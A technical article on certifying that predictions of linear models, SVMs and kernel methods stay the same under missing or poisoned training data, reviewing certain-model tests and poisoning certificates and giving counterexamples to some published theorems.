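# Certifying the Predictions of Kernel Methods When Training Data Are Uncertain

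## What it means for a prediction to be certain

Supervised learning fits a model to a training set, a table in which each row holds one example's features (the numbers the model takes as input) and its label (the answer the model should learn to give). Most such tables have blank cells, doubtful labels, or rows that someone may have tampered with, so many different tables could be the correct one. A prediction is certain if the model would make it whichever of these tables it was trained on. Database researchers who study incomplete data and machine-learning researchers who study data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training sets, both look for ways to prove that a prediction is certain. The proofs are easiest for linear models. Kernel methods, which apply linear techniques to inputs after a non-linear transformation, keep only some of the properties that those proofs rely on.

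Suppose there are two training examples on a line. The negative example, labeled −1, is at 0. The positive example, labeled +1, is somewhere between 2 and 4, but its exact position is unknown. The maximum-margin classifier puts its boundary as far as possible from both examples, which is halfway between them, so the boundary lies between 1 and 2. A test point at 5 is to the right of every such boundary, so the classifier labels it positive wherever the positive example is. The classifier labels a test point at 1.5 positive if the positive example is below 3 and negative if it is above 3.

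The classifier's score is a real number whose sign is the predicted class. If p is the unknown position and the classifier is scaled so that the score is −1 at the negative example and +1 at the positive one, then the score of a point x is 2x/p − 1. At x = 5, the score ranges from 1.5 (when p = 4) to 4 (when p = 2). At x = 1.5, it ranges from −0.25 to 0.5, so the predicted class depends on p.

The boundary moves with p, so no single classifier is optimal for every p, but the prediction at 5 never changes. If we add another positive example at 1, the boundary sits at 0.5 for every p, because the uncertain example is too far to the right to affect it. The same classifier is then optimal for every p.

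### Repairs, certain predictions and certificates

A repair is a complete version of an uncertain training set, with every doubtful entry given an allowed value. In *Certain and Approximately Certain Models for Statistical Learning*, Zhen, Aryal and colleagues (2024) study missing feature values and require a repair to keep every known entry and the shape of the table, so deleting an incomplete column does not count. The perturbation set contains every training set considered possible, which means every repair of an incomplete table or every dataset an adversary could produce within some budget.

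A prediction for one test input is certain if it stays the same whichever dataset in the perturbation set the learner trains on. The term comes from *Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (Karlaš, Li and colleagues, 2020). Zhen and colleagues define a certain model as a single model that minimises the training loss on every repair. If a certain model exists, every prediction is certain, but the test point at 5 shows that a prediction can be certain without one. Zhen and colleagues concede that their definition is restrictive and that certain models may not often exist.

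Whether a prediction is certain depends on the perturbation set. If the positive example were really at 12, the boundary would be at 6 and the point at 5 would be classified as negative. Karlaš and colleagues therefore assume that the true value of every doubtful entry is among its candidates. A certain prediction can still be wrong, since a learner can make the same mistake on every repair. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, therefore report certified accuracy, which is the share of test cases that the model classifies correctly and whose predictions no permitted change to the training labels can flip.

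A certificate is a proof that a prediction is certain. It is sound if it is never wrong, and exact if it also succeeds whenever the prediction is certain. A sound certificate that may miss some certain predictions is incomplete. In the example on the line, a point x is positive when it lies closer to p than to 0, that is, when x² − (x − p)² = 2xp − p² is above zero. For positive x, a simple certificate could subtract the largest possible p², which is 16, from the smallest possible 2xp, which is 4x. The result can never exceed the true minimum, so the certificate is sound. But it is incomplete, because it succeeds only for x above 4, whereas every point above 2 is certainly positive. At x = 2.5, the bound is −6 and the true minimum is 4. The bound is too low because it uses p = 2 in one term and p = 4 in the other.

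Incompleteness matters most when comparing models. Certified accuracy may be low because the model is fragile or because the bound is loose, and Sabanayagam and colleagues point out that the looseness varies between models.

### The worst case as a formula

Let D be the dataset on file or, if it has gaps, any one of its repairs. Write f(x; D) for the score of x after training on D, ŷ for the sign of that score, and U for the perturbation set. The prediction for x is certain when

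min over D′ in U of ŷ · f(x; D′) > 0.

Multiplying by the original class ŷ gives a positive number whenever the classes agree, whichever class it is, so one minimisation covers both. For the test point at 5, the minimum is 1.5. For the point at 1.5, an initial guess of p = 2.5 makes the original class positive, but the minimum is −0.25, so the prediction is not certain. A minimum of exactly zero is a tie, as happens at x = 2 when p = 4, and Sabanayagam and colleagues count ties as failures. The choice of repair for D doesn't affect whether a prediction is certain, because a certain prediction has the same class under every repair.

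Sabanayagam and colleagues apply this test to altered labels, and Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) apply it to altered features in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a closely related quantity in *Learning from Uncertain Data*, the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest output that any of the possible models gives for x. A class is certain when the whole range lies on one side of zero. Their method for ridge regression computes an interval that always contains the true range, so a certificate based on it is sound but can be incomplete.

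The obvious way to evaluate the minimum is to train on every dataset in U, which Zhen and colleagues treat as their baseline. This takes one training run per repair. With k doubtful entries that can each take two values, there are 2^k repairs, about a million for 20 entries and a billion for 30. Karlaš and colleagues see no alternative when the learner is a black box, and they estimate that the computation is on the order of M^N for N examples with M candidate versions each. A budget on the number of errors can still leave many datasets. If at most five of 100 binary labels are wrong, about 79 million label assignments remain.

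Missing values on a continuous scale give infinitely many repairs. Training on a sample of them can refute certainty, since one repair that yields the opposite class is enough, but it cannot establish certainty. Even a fine grid of repairs cannot establish it unless we know how the score behaves between grid points. In the line example, the score 2x/p − 1 falls steadily as p grows for any positive x, so its extremes are at p = 2 and p = 4, and two training runs are enough to decide whether the prediction is certain. Every efficient certificate relies on some structure of this kind in the learner. Karlaš and colleagues found it in nearest-neighbour classifiers, and *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) identifies it in naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier for which the check takes time of the same order as training. For learners that train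 by minimising a loss, the formula has one optimisation problem inside another (a bilevel problem), and progress depends on the form of the inner problem.

### Least squares, ridge regression and support vector machines

A linear model is a weight vector w, and its score for an input x is the inner product w·x. Least squares chooses the w that minimises ‖Xw − y‖², the sum of squared errors, where the rows of X are the training inputs and y holds the labels. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖w‖², where λ > 0. The penalty keeps the weights small and makes the solution unique. That solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix. Both are regression methods, but if the labels are −1 and +1, the sign of the score can be used as the predicted class.

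The soft-margin support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier from the start. In its primal form, training solves

minimise over w: ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i w·x_i).

The product y_i w·x_i is the margin of example i, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. An example's loss is zero if its margin is at least 1, and grows linearly as the margin falls below 1. The constant C sets the weight of these losses relative to the size of w, so a small C means strong regularisation. Examples with a margin of 1 or less are the support vectors.

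The same problem has a dual form, in which the unknowns are one number α_i per training example, its dual weight:

maximise over α: Σ_i α_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j), subject to 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C for every i.

For a linear SVM, k(x_i, x_j) is the inner product x_i·x_j. The score of a new input x is Σ_i α_i y_i k(x_i, x). The optimality conditions relate each dual weight α_i to the margin of example i: α_i is 0 when the margin exceeds 1, C when it is below 1, and anywhere between 0 and C when it is exactly 1. Removing an example with a margin above 1 therefore does not change the model, which is why the uncertain example on the line stopped mattering once there was a positive example at 1.

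Textbooks usually add an offset b to the score, which lets the boundary move away from the origin and puts an extra constraint, Σ_i α_i y_i = 0, into the dual. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2011), in *Training SVMs Without Offset*, show that dropping the offset removes this constraint and changes nothing else in the dual. In their experiments the machines without offset were about as accurate and trained considerably faster, though they note that an offset may help with kernels that are not strictly positive definite, the linear one among them. Sabanayagam and colleagues and Gosch and colleagues both certify the version without offset. (Zhen and colleagues print a primal without an offset next to a dual with the constraint. Strictly, those belong to two different machines.)

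A constant feature can replace an offset. If every input on the line has a second feature equal to 1, the examples become (0, 1) and (p, 1). With C at 1.5 or more, the SVM without offset then has the solution w = (2/p, −1), which gives the familiar score 2x/p − 1. The dual weights are 1 + 2/p² for the negative example and 2/p² for the positive one. Both depend on p, so a missing feature value in one example also affects the weight of a complete example.

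### Kernels

A kernel is a function k(x, z) that equals the inner product of Φ(x) and Φ(z), where Φ maps inputs into a feature space. *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, 2008) explains that a method using inputs only through inner products can work linearly in the feature space without computing Φ. The method's boundary in the original space can then be curved.

The polynomial kernel is (x·z + c)^q, where the degree q is a whole number and the constant c is at least zero. For single numbers, with c = 1 and q = 2, it expands to 1 + 2xz + x²z², the inner product of (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·z, z²). The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), with γ above zero. It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions. Even in the quadratic case, a missing value that ranges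 over an interval traces a curve in the feature space, because x and x² change together, so arguments that rely on straight segments no longer apply directly.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a neural network at two inputs is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters at those inputs, averaged over the parameters' random initial values. In the infinite-width limit, training the network with the soft-margin loss gives the same classifier as an SVM with this kernel, so a certificate for the SVM also holds for the network.

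The training inputs enter the dual only through the numbers k(x_i, x_j), which form the kernel matrix. Two datasets with the same labels and the same kernel matrix therefore yield the same dual problem, even if their inputs differ. Gosch and colleagues use this to replace the set of possible datasets with a set of possible kernel matrices. On the line, with the constant feature included, the kernel is xz + 1, and the kernel matrix has three entries equal to 1 and a fourth equal to p² + 1. The missing position p affects training only through that fourth entry, which lies between 5 and 17. Prediction also requires the kernel values between the test input and the training inputs, and the value for the uncertain example is px + 1. Flipping a label, by contrast, changes signs among the products y_i y_j but leaves the kernel matrix unchanged.

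### From certain answers to poisoning

The idea is older than its use in machine learning. According to Console, Guagliardo and colleagues (2020) in *Coping with Incomplete Data*, database theorists proposed in the late 1970s that a query on an incomplete database should return its certain answers, those that hold in every complete database the incomplete one could represent. In their example, a payments table lists two customers, and the order number of the second payment is missing. A query for customers who paid for order o2 or for some other order should return both customers, whatever the missing number is. SQL, the standard query language, returns only the first. Imieliński and Lipski (1984) described how to define query operations on tables with unknown values so that the answers are correct, though possibly incomplete.

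The word "repair" comes from related research on inconsistent databases. In *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, Wijsen traces it to a 1999 article by Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki, in which a repair is a consistent database reached by some minimal change. In his example, a table lists one supplier's status as both 10 and 15, and another's as 20. The first supplier's status is uncertain, but it is lower than the second's in every repair.

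Karlaš and colleagues replace the query with a classifier, with data cleaning in mind. If a prediction is certain, further cleaning of the training set cannot change it, because the true dataset is one of the repairs already covered. For other predictions, they count how many repairs support each class, which gives a graded measure. Bian and colleagues call the same property "certifiably robust" and illustrate it with an insurer that wants to predict which customers will leave. One training record does not show whether the customer lives in the United States, so there are two repairs. For one new customer, the two resulting classifiers agree, and the insurer does not need to fill in the missing entry. For another, they disagree, and someone has to find out where the person in the incomplete record lives.

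Poisoning certificates address the same question when an adversary may have altered the training data. The perturbation set could then contain every dataset with at most r altered labels, or every dataset in which the features of certain examples have moved by no more than a distance δ. The location of a missing value is known, but an adversary who can alter r labels also chooses which ones, so the set must include every possible choice. Results are often reported as a certified radius, the largest number of training changes for which the prediction is proven to stay the same. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) call a certificate exact when this number is the true maximum rather than a lower bound on it.

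Much of the literature on robustness certificates concerns changes to the test input. There the model is fixed, and the minimum runs over inputs near x. Zhu and colleagues distinguish this test-time robustness from training-time robustness, in which the input is fixed and the model changes. Neither implies the other. In the one-dimensional example, a test point at 2.01 is certainly positive under every repair, yet with the model for p = 2.5, whose boundary is at 1.25, moving the point by 0.8 can make it negative. For a fixed linear model, the test-time check is a short calculation, since moving x by a distance δ changes the score by at most δ‖w‖. This calculation does not work for the training-time check, because w is not fixed. Backdoor attacks alter both the training data and the test input, so certifying against them requires a certificate that covers both together. Gosch and colleagues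 provide one for perturbed features.

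## Linear models with missing feature values

A certain model is one that is optimal whatever the missing feature values are. For linear regression and the linear SVM, we can test whether such a model exists even if a missing value can be any real number. Zhen and colleagues derived the tests by working out when a fixed model meets the condition for optimality for all possible missing values. The tests take one or two training runs, although the SVM test needs a correction.

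### Linear regression

The least-squares loss ‖Xw − y‖² is convex in w, so a weight vector minimises it exactly when the gradient there is zero. For feature j, that means

Σ_i (w·x_i − y_i) x_ij = 0.

Suppose the value of feature j is missing in row m, and call it t. If we hold any other missing values fixed, t appears only in the term for row m. The score in that row is w_j t + a, where a is the contribution of the other features, so the condition becomes

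w_j t² + (a − y_m) t + r = 0,

where r is the sum of the terms for the other rows. A certain model has to satisfy this equation for every t. A quadratic that is zero for every t has only zero coefficients, so w_j = 0, a = y_m and r = 0. The model ignores feature j, and the other features predict the label of row m exactly. Since the argument applies to every missing entry, a certain model gives every incomplete feature a coefficient of zero.

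To find the candidate, we train on the complete features alone and set the remaining coefficients to zero. Let e = y − Xw be its residual, the vector of its errors on the training set. (In their proofs, Zhen and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only changes the signs.) Their Theorem 4.2 states that a certain model exists if and only if every incomplete feature j meets two conditions:

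- e_i = 0 in every row i where x_ij is missing;
- Σ_i x_ij e_i = 0, where the sum runs over the rows in which x_ij is known.

Together, these make the residual orthogonal to the column for feature j, however we fill in its missing values. Least squares projects y onto the span of the columns, and adding a column orthogonal to the residual does not change the projection.

Suppose a dataset has three rows in which the complete feature is (1, 1, 1), the labels are (3, 1, 2) and the second feature is (5, 5, missing). Training on the complete feature gives a coefficient of 2, the mean label, and a residual of (1, −1, 0). The residual is zero in the third row, and 5·1 + 5·(−1) = 0, so the coefficients (2, 0) are optimal for every repair. If the second 5 is changed to 4, the sum becomes 5 − 4 = 1, so there is no certain model. The coefficients (−7, 2) fit all three labels exactly if the missing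 value is 4.5, but the best second coefficient is 1/14 if it is 0.

A certain model for least squares may not be the only optimum. If the missing value in the original example is 5, the second column is five times the first, and any coefficients with w₁ + 5w₂ = 2 fit equally well. For the input (1, −10), the coefficients (2, 0) give a score of 2 and (0, 0.4) give −4. So a certain model makes every prediction certain only if the learner returns that model whenever it is optimal. Ridge regression avoids this problem because its optimum is unique. The ridge penalty adds λw_j to the condition for feature j, but this does not affect the argument, so the same two conditions apply to the residual of ridge regression on the complete features.

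Following the theorem closely, the algorithm trains once on the complete features and computes the residual. It then checks each incomplete column and reports that no certain model exists if an entry is missing in a row with a nonzero residual, or if the products x_ij e_i for the known entries do not sum to zero. If every column passes, it returns the candidate. With n rows and d features, training takes on the order of nd² operations by the standard formula and the checks take at most about nd, so the whole algorithm takes roughly as many operations as one training run.

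The conditions are strict, and narrowing the range of a missing value hardly relaxes them. The same conditions apply even if each missing entry has only three possible values, because a quadratic with three roots must be zero everywhere.

### The linear SVM

The SVM loss is also convex, but the loss of an example has a kink where its margin is 1, so the optimality condition uses a subgradient. In terms of the dual weights, w is optimal when

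w = Σ_i α_i y_i x_i,

where the α_i satisfy the margin conditions from the previous section. The term ½‖w‖² makes the optimum unique, so here a certain model does make every prediction certain.

Suppose a certain model gave some incomplete example a margin below 1 in one of the repairs. Its dual weight is then C. We can move the example's missing value x_ij as far as we like in at least one direction without raising the margin, so its contribution to w_j, C y_i x_ij, grows without limit. Only examples with a margin of exactly 1 have dual weights that can change, and those weights cannot exceed C, so they cannot cancel the growth. Every incomplete example must therefore have a margin of at least 1 in every repair.

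That forces w_j = 0 for every incomplete feature. The margin changes by y_i w_j for each unit of the missing value, so if w_j were nonzero, some value would push the margin below 1. In the one-dimensional example with a second positive point at 1, a certain model existed only because the uncertain position had to lie between 2 and 4.

Lemma 5.1 of Zhen and colleagues divides the possibilities into two cases. Either every incomplete example has a margin above 1 in every repair, or at least one has a margin of exactly 1 and none falls below it. In the first case, no incomplete example is ever a support vector, so deleting them all leaves the model unchanged and we can find the certain model by training on the complete examples alone. Call the result w⋄. The first set of conditions in Theorem 5.4 requires that

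- w⋄_j = 0 for every incomplete feature j;
- y_i Σ_j w⋄_j x_ij > 1 for every incomplete example i, where the sum runs over its known features.

For instance, let the complete examples be (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, 1) with label −1, and let C be at least ½. Each complete example then has a dual weight of ½, and w⋄ = (1, 0). An incomplete example (3, missing) with label +1 has a margin of 3 whatever the missing value is, so w⋄ is a certain model. If the negative example is at (−1, −1) instead, then w⋄ = (½, ½), and a missing value of −10 would give the incomplete example a margin of −3.5, so w⋄ is not a certain model.

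*When Can We Ignore Missing Data in Model Training?* (Zhen, Chabada and Termehchy, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, used only this first set, which misses ties. Suppose the training data are a complete example (1, 0) and an incomplete example (1, missing), both positive, and C is at least 1. The model (1, 0) is then optimal for every repair, but the incomplete example has a margin of exactly 1, so the strict inequality fails.

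Theorem 5.4 therefore adds a second set of conditions. We fill in the missing values arbitrarily, train a model w′ on the result, and accept it if w′_j = 0 for every incomplete feature and the known features give every incomplete example a margin of at least 1. Every certain model passes, but so do some models that are not certain, so the theorem is wrong as stated. One counterexample has an incomplete example (1, missing) with label +1 and a complete example (−3, 0) with label −1, again with C of at least 1. Filling in 0 gives w′ = (1, 0), which passes. Filling in 1 gives w′ = (½, ½), so no certain model exists. The first model classifies the input (1, −2) as positive, and the second classifies it as negative.

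To correct the test, we can drop the second set of conditions and replace "> 1" with "≥ 1" in the first. A margin of exactly 1 allows a dual weight of zero, so if w⋄ passes, the incomplete examples can all have zero dual weight, which makes w⋄ optimal for every repair.

The corrected test also never misses a certain model. Suppose a certain model w different from w⋄ existed. Under w, the incomplete examples have margins of at least 1 and add nothing to the loss. On the complete examples, w⋄ has a lower loss than w, and so does any model close enough to w⋄. At least one of these nearby models has a nonzero weight on every incomplete feature, so some repair gives every incomplete example a margin above 1 under that model. The model then has a lower loss than w on that repair, which contradicts the assumption that w is optimal for every repair. In the counterexample above, w⋄ is (⅓, 0) and the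 incomplete example has a margin of ⅓, so the corrected test rightly rejects w⋄.

The published algorithm first trains w⋄ and checks the first set of conditions. If they fail, it trains w′ on an arbitrary repair and checks the second set. Checking the conditions takes one pass over the weights and the incomplete examples, so the algorithm takes at most about as long as two training runs, and the corrected version requires only one run.

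Both derivations rely on the loss being convex in the weights, which makes first-order conditions necessary and sufficient for a model to be optimal. They also rely on the score being linear in each missing value, so a missing value can change the score without limit if its feature has a nonzero weight. A kernel SVM also has a convex loss, but its score is generally not linear in the missing values, so its tests take a different form.

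### Experiments

In the 2023 paper, Zhen and colleagues tried the tests on synthetic data built to satisfy their conditions, with 1,000 to 100,000 records, 5,000 features and gaps at rates from 0.2 to 0.5. They compared the tests with ActiveClean, a method by Krishnan and colleagues that repeatedly samples records, has a person clean them and updates the model by a gradient step. ActiveClean kept cleaning records even though a certain model existed from the start. Both approaches had perfect test scores and similar running times. The experiment confirms that the tests can avoid unnecessary cleaning when their conditions hold, but it does not measure how often they hold.

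In their 2024 paper, Zhen and colleagues deleted values at random from three complete datasets, leaving gaps in 0.1, 1, 5 or 10 percent of the examples. Gisette contains images of the handwritten digits 4 and 9, described by 5,000 features. Malware and TUANDROMD contain examples of malicious and harmless software, described by 6,825 and 241 features respectively. For the linear SVM, Zhen and colleagues report that certain models exist with gaps in up to 5 percent of the examples in Malware and up to 1 percent in the other two. A feature's weight is exactly zero if, for example, the feature is zero in every support vector, which is more likely in datasets with many features and many zeros.

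On the Gisette dataset, with values missing from 1 percent of the examples, the imputation methods filled in 135 examples and ActiveClean cleaned about 60, while the certain model needed no cleaning. Checking for a certain model took 2.2 seconds. Dropping the incomplete examples took 0.9 seconds, filling in each missing value with the feature's mean took 1.4, nearest-neighbour imputation took 17.9 and ActiveClean took 20.3. A deep-learning imputer did not finish within an hour.

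These results are averages over only the corrupted versions in which a certain model exists, so they don't measure how common certain models are. The accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Since the SVM optimum is unique, every imputation should give the same model when a certain model exists. Yet on Gisette with values missing from 0.1 percent of the examples, the accuracy is 97.6 percent with mean imputation, 96.6 percent with nearest-neighbour imputation and 97.4 percent for the certain model. Either the solvers did not reach the optimum or the check accepted datasets that have no certain model.

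The eight datasets with naturally missing values are more informative about frequency. The table compares the time for the check with the time to drop the incomplete data and train.

| Dataset | Learner | Examples | Share with gaps | Certain model | Check (s) | Drop and train (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | Regression | 34,302 | 9.04% | Yes | 7.11 | 0.13 |
| COVID | Regression | 60,229 | 53.67% | Yes | 438.79 | 0.28 |
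| Communities | Regression | 1,595 | 93.67% | No | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| Air-Quality | Regression | 7,192 | 90.99% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Intel-Sensor | Linear SVM | 1,850,945 | 4.05% | No | 276.01 | 273.24 |
| Water-Potability | Linear SVM | 2,620 | 39.00% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Online Education | Linear SVM | 7,026 | 35.48% | No | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Breast Cancer | Linear SVM | 559 | 1.97% | No | 0.01 | 0.00 |

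Certain models existed for two of the four regression datasets and none of the four classification datasets. The two were the NFL data, where the task is to predict the score difference between two football teams from a log of plays, and the COVID data, where it is to predict how many hospitals expect critical staff shortages. For both, the certain model's test mean squared error rounds to zero, which suggests that the complete features almost determine the label. If a linear model on those features fits the training labels perfectly, its residual is zero in every row and both conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold automatically. Zhen and colleagues found that the incomplete features in these datasets were irrelevant to the label. In the COVID data, they were recently added columns.

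The certain models made it unnecessary to fill in 3,101 incomplete examples in the NFL data and 32,325 in the COVID data. They save less human work when compared with ActiveClean, which cleaned on average only 12 examples in the NFL data and about 34 in the COVID data, though its test errors were slightly higher. Mean imputation took less than a second on each dataset and had the same error as the certain model after rounding. The check adds a guarantee, available before anyone knows the missing values, that the choice of imputation cannot improve the training loss.

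The COVID check took over 1,500 times as long as dropping the incomplete data and training on the rest, which is surprising for an algorithm that should take about as long as one training run. The table has only about 11 million entries, and checking them takes far fewer operations than least squares on all 188 features. The slowness probably comes from the implementation. Nearest-neighbour imputation took even longer, at 588 seconds, and the deep-learning imputer took 1,944 seconds.

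The SVM results for Breast Cancer also call for caution. Accuracy was 65.94 percent with every form of imputation and 34.05 percent after dropping the incomplete examples. These figures add up to almost exactly 100, as they would if one model put every test case in one class and the other model put every case in the other class. Linear SVMs reach about 96 percent on the same dataset in a later paper, *Learning Over Dirty Data with Minimal Repairs* (Zhen, Prayoga and colleagues, 2025). The earlier models were therefore probably badly trained, which matters because the check relies on a trained model. Still, to pass the check, a well-trained SVM would have to give a weight of exactly zero to every incomplete feature, which is unlikely with only ten features.

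### Are certain models too rare to be useful?

For regression, the test will almost always fail. If the labels contain continuous random noise, the probability that the residual in a given row is exactly zero is zero, unless the complete features can fit that row whatever its label is. In practice, the test mainly detects datasets whose complete features already explain the label perfectly, at least in the rows with missing values.

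A perfect fit can also be a sign of overfitting. With at least as many linearly independent complete features as rows, least squares fits any labels exactly, so a certain model always exists, even if it predicts new cases badly. Zhen and colleagues warned in 2023 that leaving out incomplete features or examples can cause overfitting when many values are missing.

Zhen and colleagues argue that a failed check takes little extra time and a successful one can save a great deal of cleaning. The running times mostly support the first claim. On the six datasets without a certain model, the check took at most about three seconds longer than training after dropping the incomplete data. A successful check saves a lot of work if someone would otherwise have to investigate thousands of missing values by hand, so even a small chance of success justifies running it in that case, but it saves little if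 mean imputation is acceptable.

The group has since moved towards partial cleaning. In the 2025 paper, Zhen and colleagues assume that each missing value has a known range and look for the smallest set of incomplete examples that must be filled in to guarantee a certain model. For a linear SVM, their approximate method selected about two of the 11 incomplete examples in Breast Cancer and about 30 percent of those in three other datasets with naturally missing values. Accuracy was within two percentage points of full imputation. The true sets may be larger, because the method can overlook examples that belong in them. The three results so close to 30 percent may also reflect a limit set in the experiments. Another way to relax the requirement is to accept an approximately certain model, whose training loss is close to the optimum for every repair.

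Many individual predictions can be certain even when no certain model exists. In the regression example with second feature (5, 4, missing), the best coefficients depend on the missing value, but the score for the input (1, 5) stays between about 1.92 and 3.08 whatever that value is, so its sign never changes. The tests for a certain model cannot detect this because they only check whether one set of weights is optimal for every repair.

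## Linear models whose missing values lie in known ranges

If every missing value has a known range, we can check a fixed linear model against all repairs in a single pass. Suppose a linear SVM trained on the complete examples has weights (1, −2), and an incomplete positive example is (3, t), with t between 0 and 0.5. Its margin is 3 − 2t, which has a minimum of 2 at t = 0.5. This is above 1, so the example doesn't affect the model in any repair, and (1, −2) is a certain model. If t were unbounded, a certain model would need a weight of zero on the second feature.

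An example with several missing values is no harder to handle than an example with one. Each missing value contributes its own term y_i w_j x_ij to the margin, so we can set each value separately to the end of its range that makes its term smallest. For 20 missing values, this takes 20 comparisons.

If every incomplete example passes this test, the model trained on the complete examples is certain. But when the ranges are bounded, a certain model can exist even if an example fails. For example, suppose C = 1 and the training data are two positive examples, a complete one at (0, 1) and an incomplete one at (0.5, t), with t between 0 and 0.5. The model (0.5, 1) is optimal for every t. The incomplete example's margin is 0.25 + t, which is below 1, so its dual weight is always 1 and it adds t to the model's second weight. The complete example's margin is exactly 1, so its dual weight can adjust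 to 1 − t, which keeps the model's second weight at 1.

### How retraining complicates the problem

In general, the model changes with the missing values, and it can change in complicated ways. Take the regression example with complete feature (1, 1, 1), second feature (5, 4, t) and labels (3, 1, 2), and let t lie between 0 and 10. The least-squares coefficients are

w₁ = 2 − (9 + t)/(2t² − 18t + 42) and w₂ = 3/(2t² − 18t + 42).

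The score of the input (1, 0) is w₁. The last column of the table shows how far the loss of the fixed coefficients (2, 0) exceeds the lowest possible loss.

| t | Best coefficients | Excess loss of (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.79, 0.07) | 0.07 |
| 3 | (0, 0.50) | 0.50 |
| 4.5 | (−7, 2) | 2 |
| 6.25 | (0, 0.39) | 0.39 |
| 10 | (1.69, 0.05) | 0.05 |

The score at (1, 0) is positive at both ends of the range but negative whenever t is between 3 and 6.25. Training on the two extreme repairs would therefore make the prediction look certain when it is not. At t = 4.5, the second feature's deviations from its mean, (0.5, −0.5, 0), are proportional to the labels' deviations from theirs, (1, −1, 0), so the model can fit all three labels exactly by giving the second feature a large coefficient.

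The same thing can happen in any least-squares problem. The solution contains (XᵀX)⁻¹, whose entries are ratios of polynomials in the missing values, and these ratios can rise and fall between the ends of a range. The weights of an SVM behave similarly, except that their formula also changes whenever an example starts or stops being a support vector.

### Approximately certain models

Since a certain model rarely exists, Zhen and colleagues also consider models that are nearly optimal for every repair. Let L(w, X) be the training loss of the weights w on the repair X. The excess loss of w on X is

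h(w, X) = L(w, X) − min over v of L(v, X).

A model w is approximately certain if h(w, X) ≤ e for every repair X, where e is a threshold that the user chooses. Setting e = 0 gives the definition of a certain model.

Let g(w) be the largest excess loss of w over all repairs. An approximately certain model exists if some w has g(w) ≤ e, so we want to minimise g. If the loss is convex in w, then so is the excess loss for a fixed repair, because the lowest achievable loss that we subtract does not depend on w. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so g is also convex and every local minimum of g is global. But evaluating g even once requires finding the worst repair for a given w, and the excess loss is generally not convex in the missing values.

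For an SVM, a small excess loss can also prove that a prediction is certain. Because the SVM loss includes the term ½‖w‖², a model at distance r from the optimum has an excess loss of at least ½r². If w is approximately certain with threshold e, the optimal model for every repair lies within √(2e) of w, so its score at x differs from w·x by at most √(2e)‖x‖. The prediction at x is therefore certain if |w·x| > √(2e)‖x‖. This guarantee doesn't hold for plain least squares. In the table, the model (2, 0) has an excess loss of at most 2 for every repair, but its score at (1, 0) is 2, while the optimal model for one repair has a score of −7 there.

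### Do the ends of the ranges suffice?

An edge repair sets every missing value to the lower or upper end of its range. Theorem 8.2 of the 2024 paper states that, for linear regression and the SVM, the largest excess loss over all repairs equals the largest over the edge repairs alone. If this were true, we could compute g from finitely many repairs.

The table contradicts it, because the excess loss of (2, 0) is only 0.07 and 0.05 at the two edge repairs but 2 at t = 4.5. With a threshold of 0.1, we would accept (2, 0) if we checked only the edge repairs, although no model keeps its excess loss below 1.5 for every t between 0 and 10.

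In their proof in the preprint, Zhen and colleagues move a missing value from the interior of its range towards an end. They argue that the loss of w then grows without limit, while the lowest possible loss can never exceed that of the best model that uses only the complete features. This argument requires a wide range and a nonzero coefficient in w for the incomplete feature. With coefficients (2, 0), the second feature has no effect, so the loss is 2 for every t, and the excess loss varies only because the lowest possible loss does.

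The preprint states the theorem for any ranges. The published version restricts it to infinite ranges, which Zhen and colleagues suggest approximating with wide finite ones. The example contradicts this version too, because the excess loss of (2, 0) falls to zero as t goes to plus or minus infinity but is 2 at t = 4.5. The restriction also leaves the theorem with little use. When ranges are infinite, a model with a nonzero coefficient on an incomplete feature has unbounded excess loss and cannot be approximately certain. Only models that ignore every incomplete feature could be, and the proof does not cover those.

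With k missing values there are 2^k edge repairs, so the algorithm for finding approximately certain models uses a random sample of them. It trains a model on each sampled repair to find the lowest possible loss there, then searches for the weights that minimise the largest excess loss over the sample. If this minimised value is at most e, the algorithm returns those weights. Otherwise, it reports that no approximately certain model exists. For finite ranges, we can trust a negative answer if the optimisation has converged, because the sampled repairs are enough to rule out every model. A positive answer doesn't guarantee that the excess loss is at most e for edge repairs outside the sample or repairs in the interior of the ranges.

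For linear regression, Zhen and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that needs no sampling. At each gradient step, it finds the edge repair of each example that gives the largest squared error. This is easy because the largest error occurs at either the highest or the lowest score. The method requires the error of each example's worst edge repair to exceed that of any other edge repair of the example by at least the lowest loss attainable with the complete features. For models that ignore the incomplete features, every edge repair gives the same error, so the condition fails unless the complete features fit the labels perfectly.

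We can bound the SVM's excess loss soundly with a single training run. Incomplete examples can only add to the loss, so the minimum loss on any repair is at least the minimum loss on the complete examples alone. The model trained on the complete examples attains the latter minimum, so its excess loss is at most its total loss on the incomplete examples, which we can maximise one missing value at a time.

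If t in the opening example could be as high as 1.2, the margin could fall to 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.4C. With C = 0.1 and no other incomplete examples, the model (1, −2) is approximately certain with a threshold of 0.04, and retraining can change the score of an input of length 1 by at most about 0.28. The bound becomes loose when many incomplete examples have low margins, because it adds their worst-case losses.

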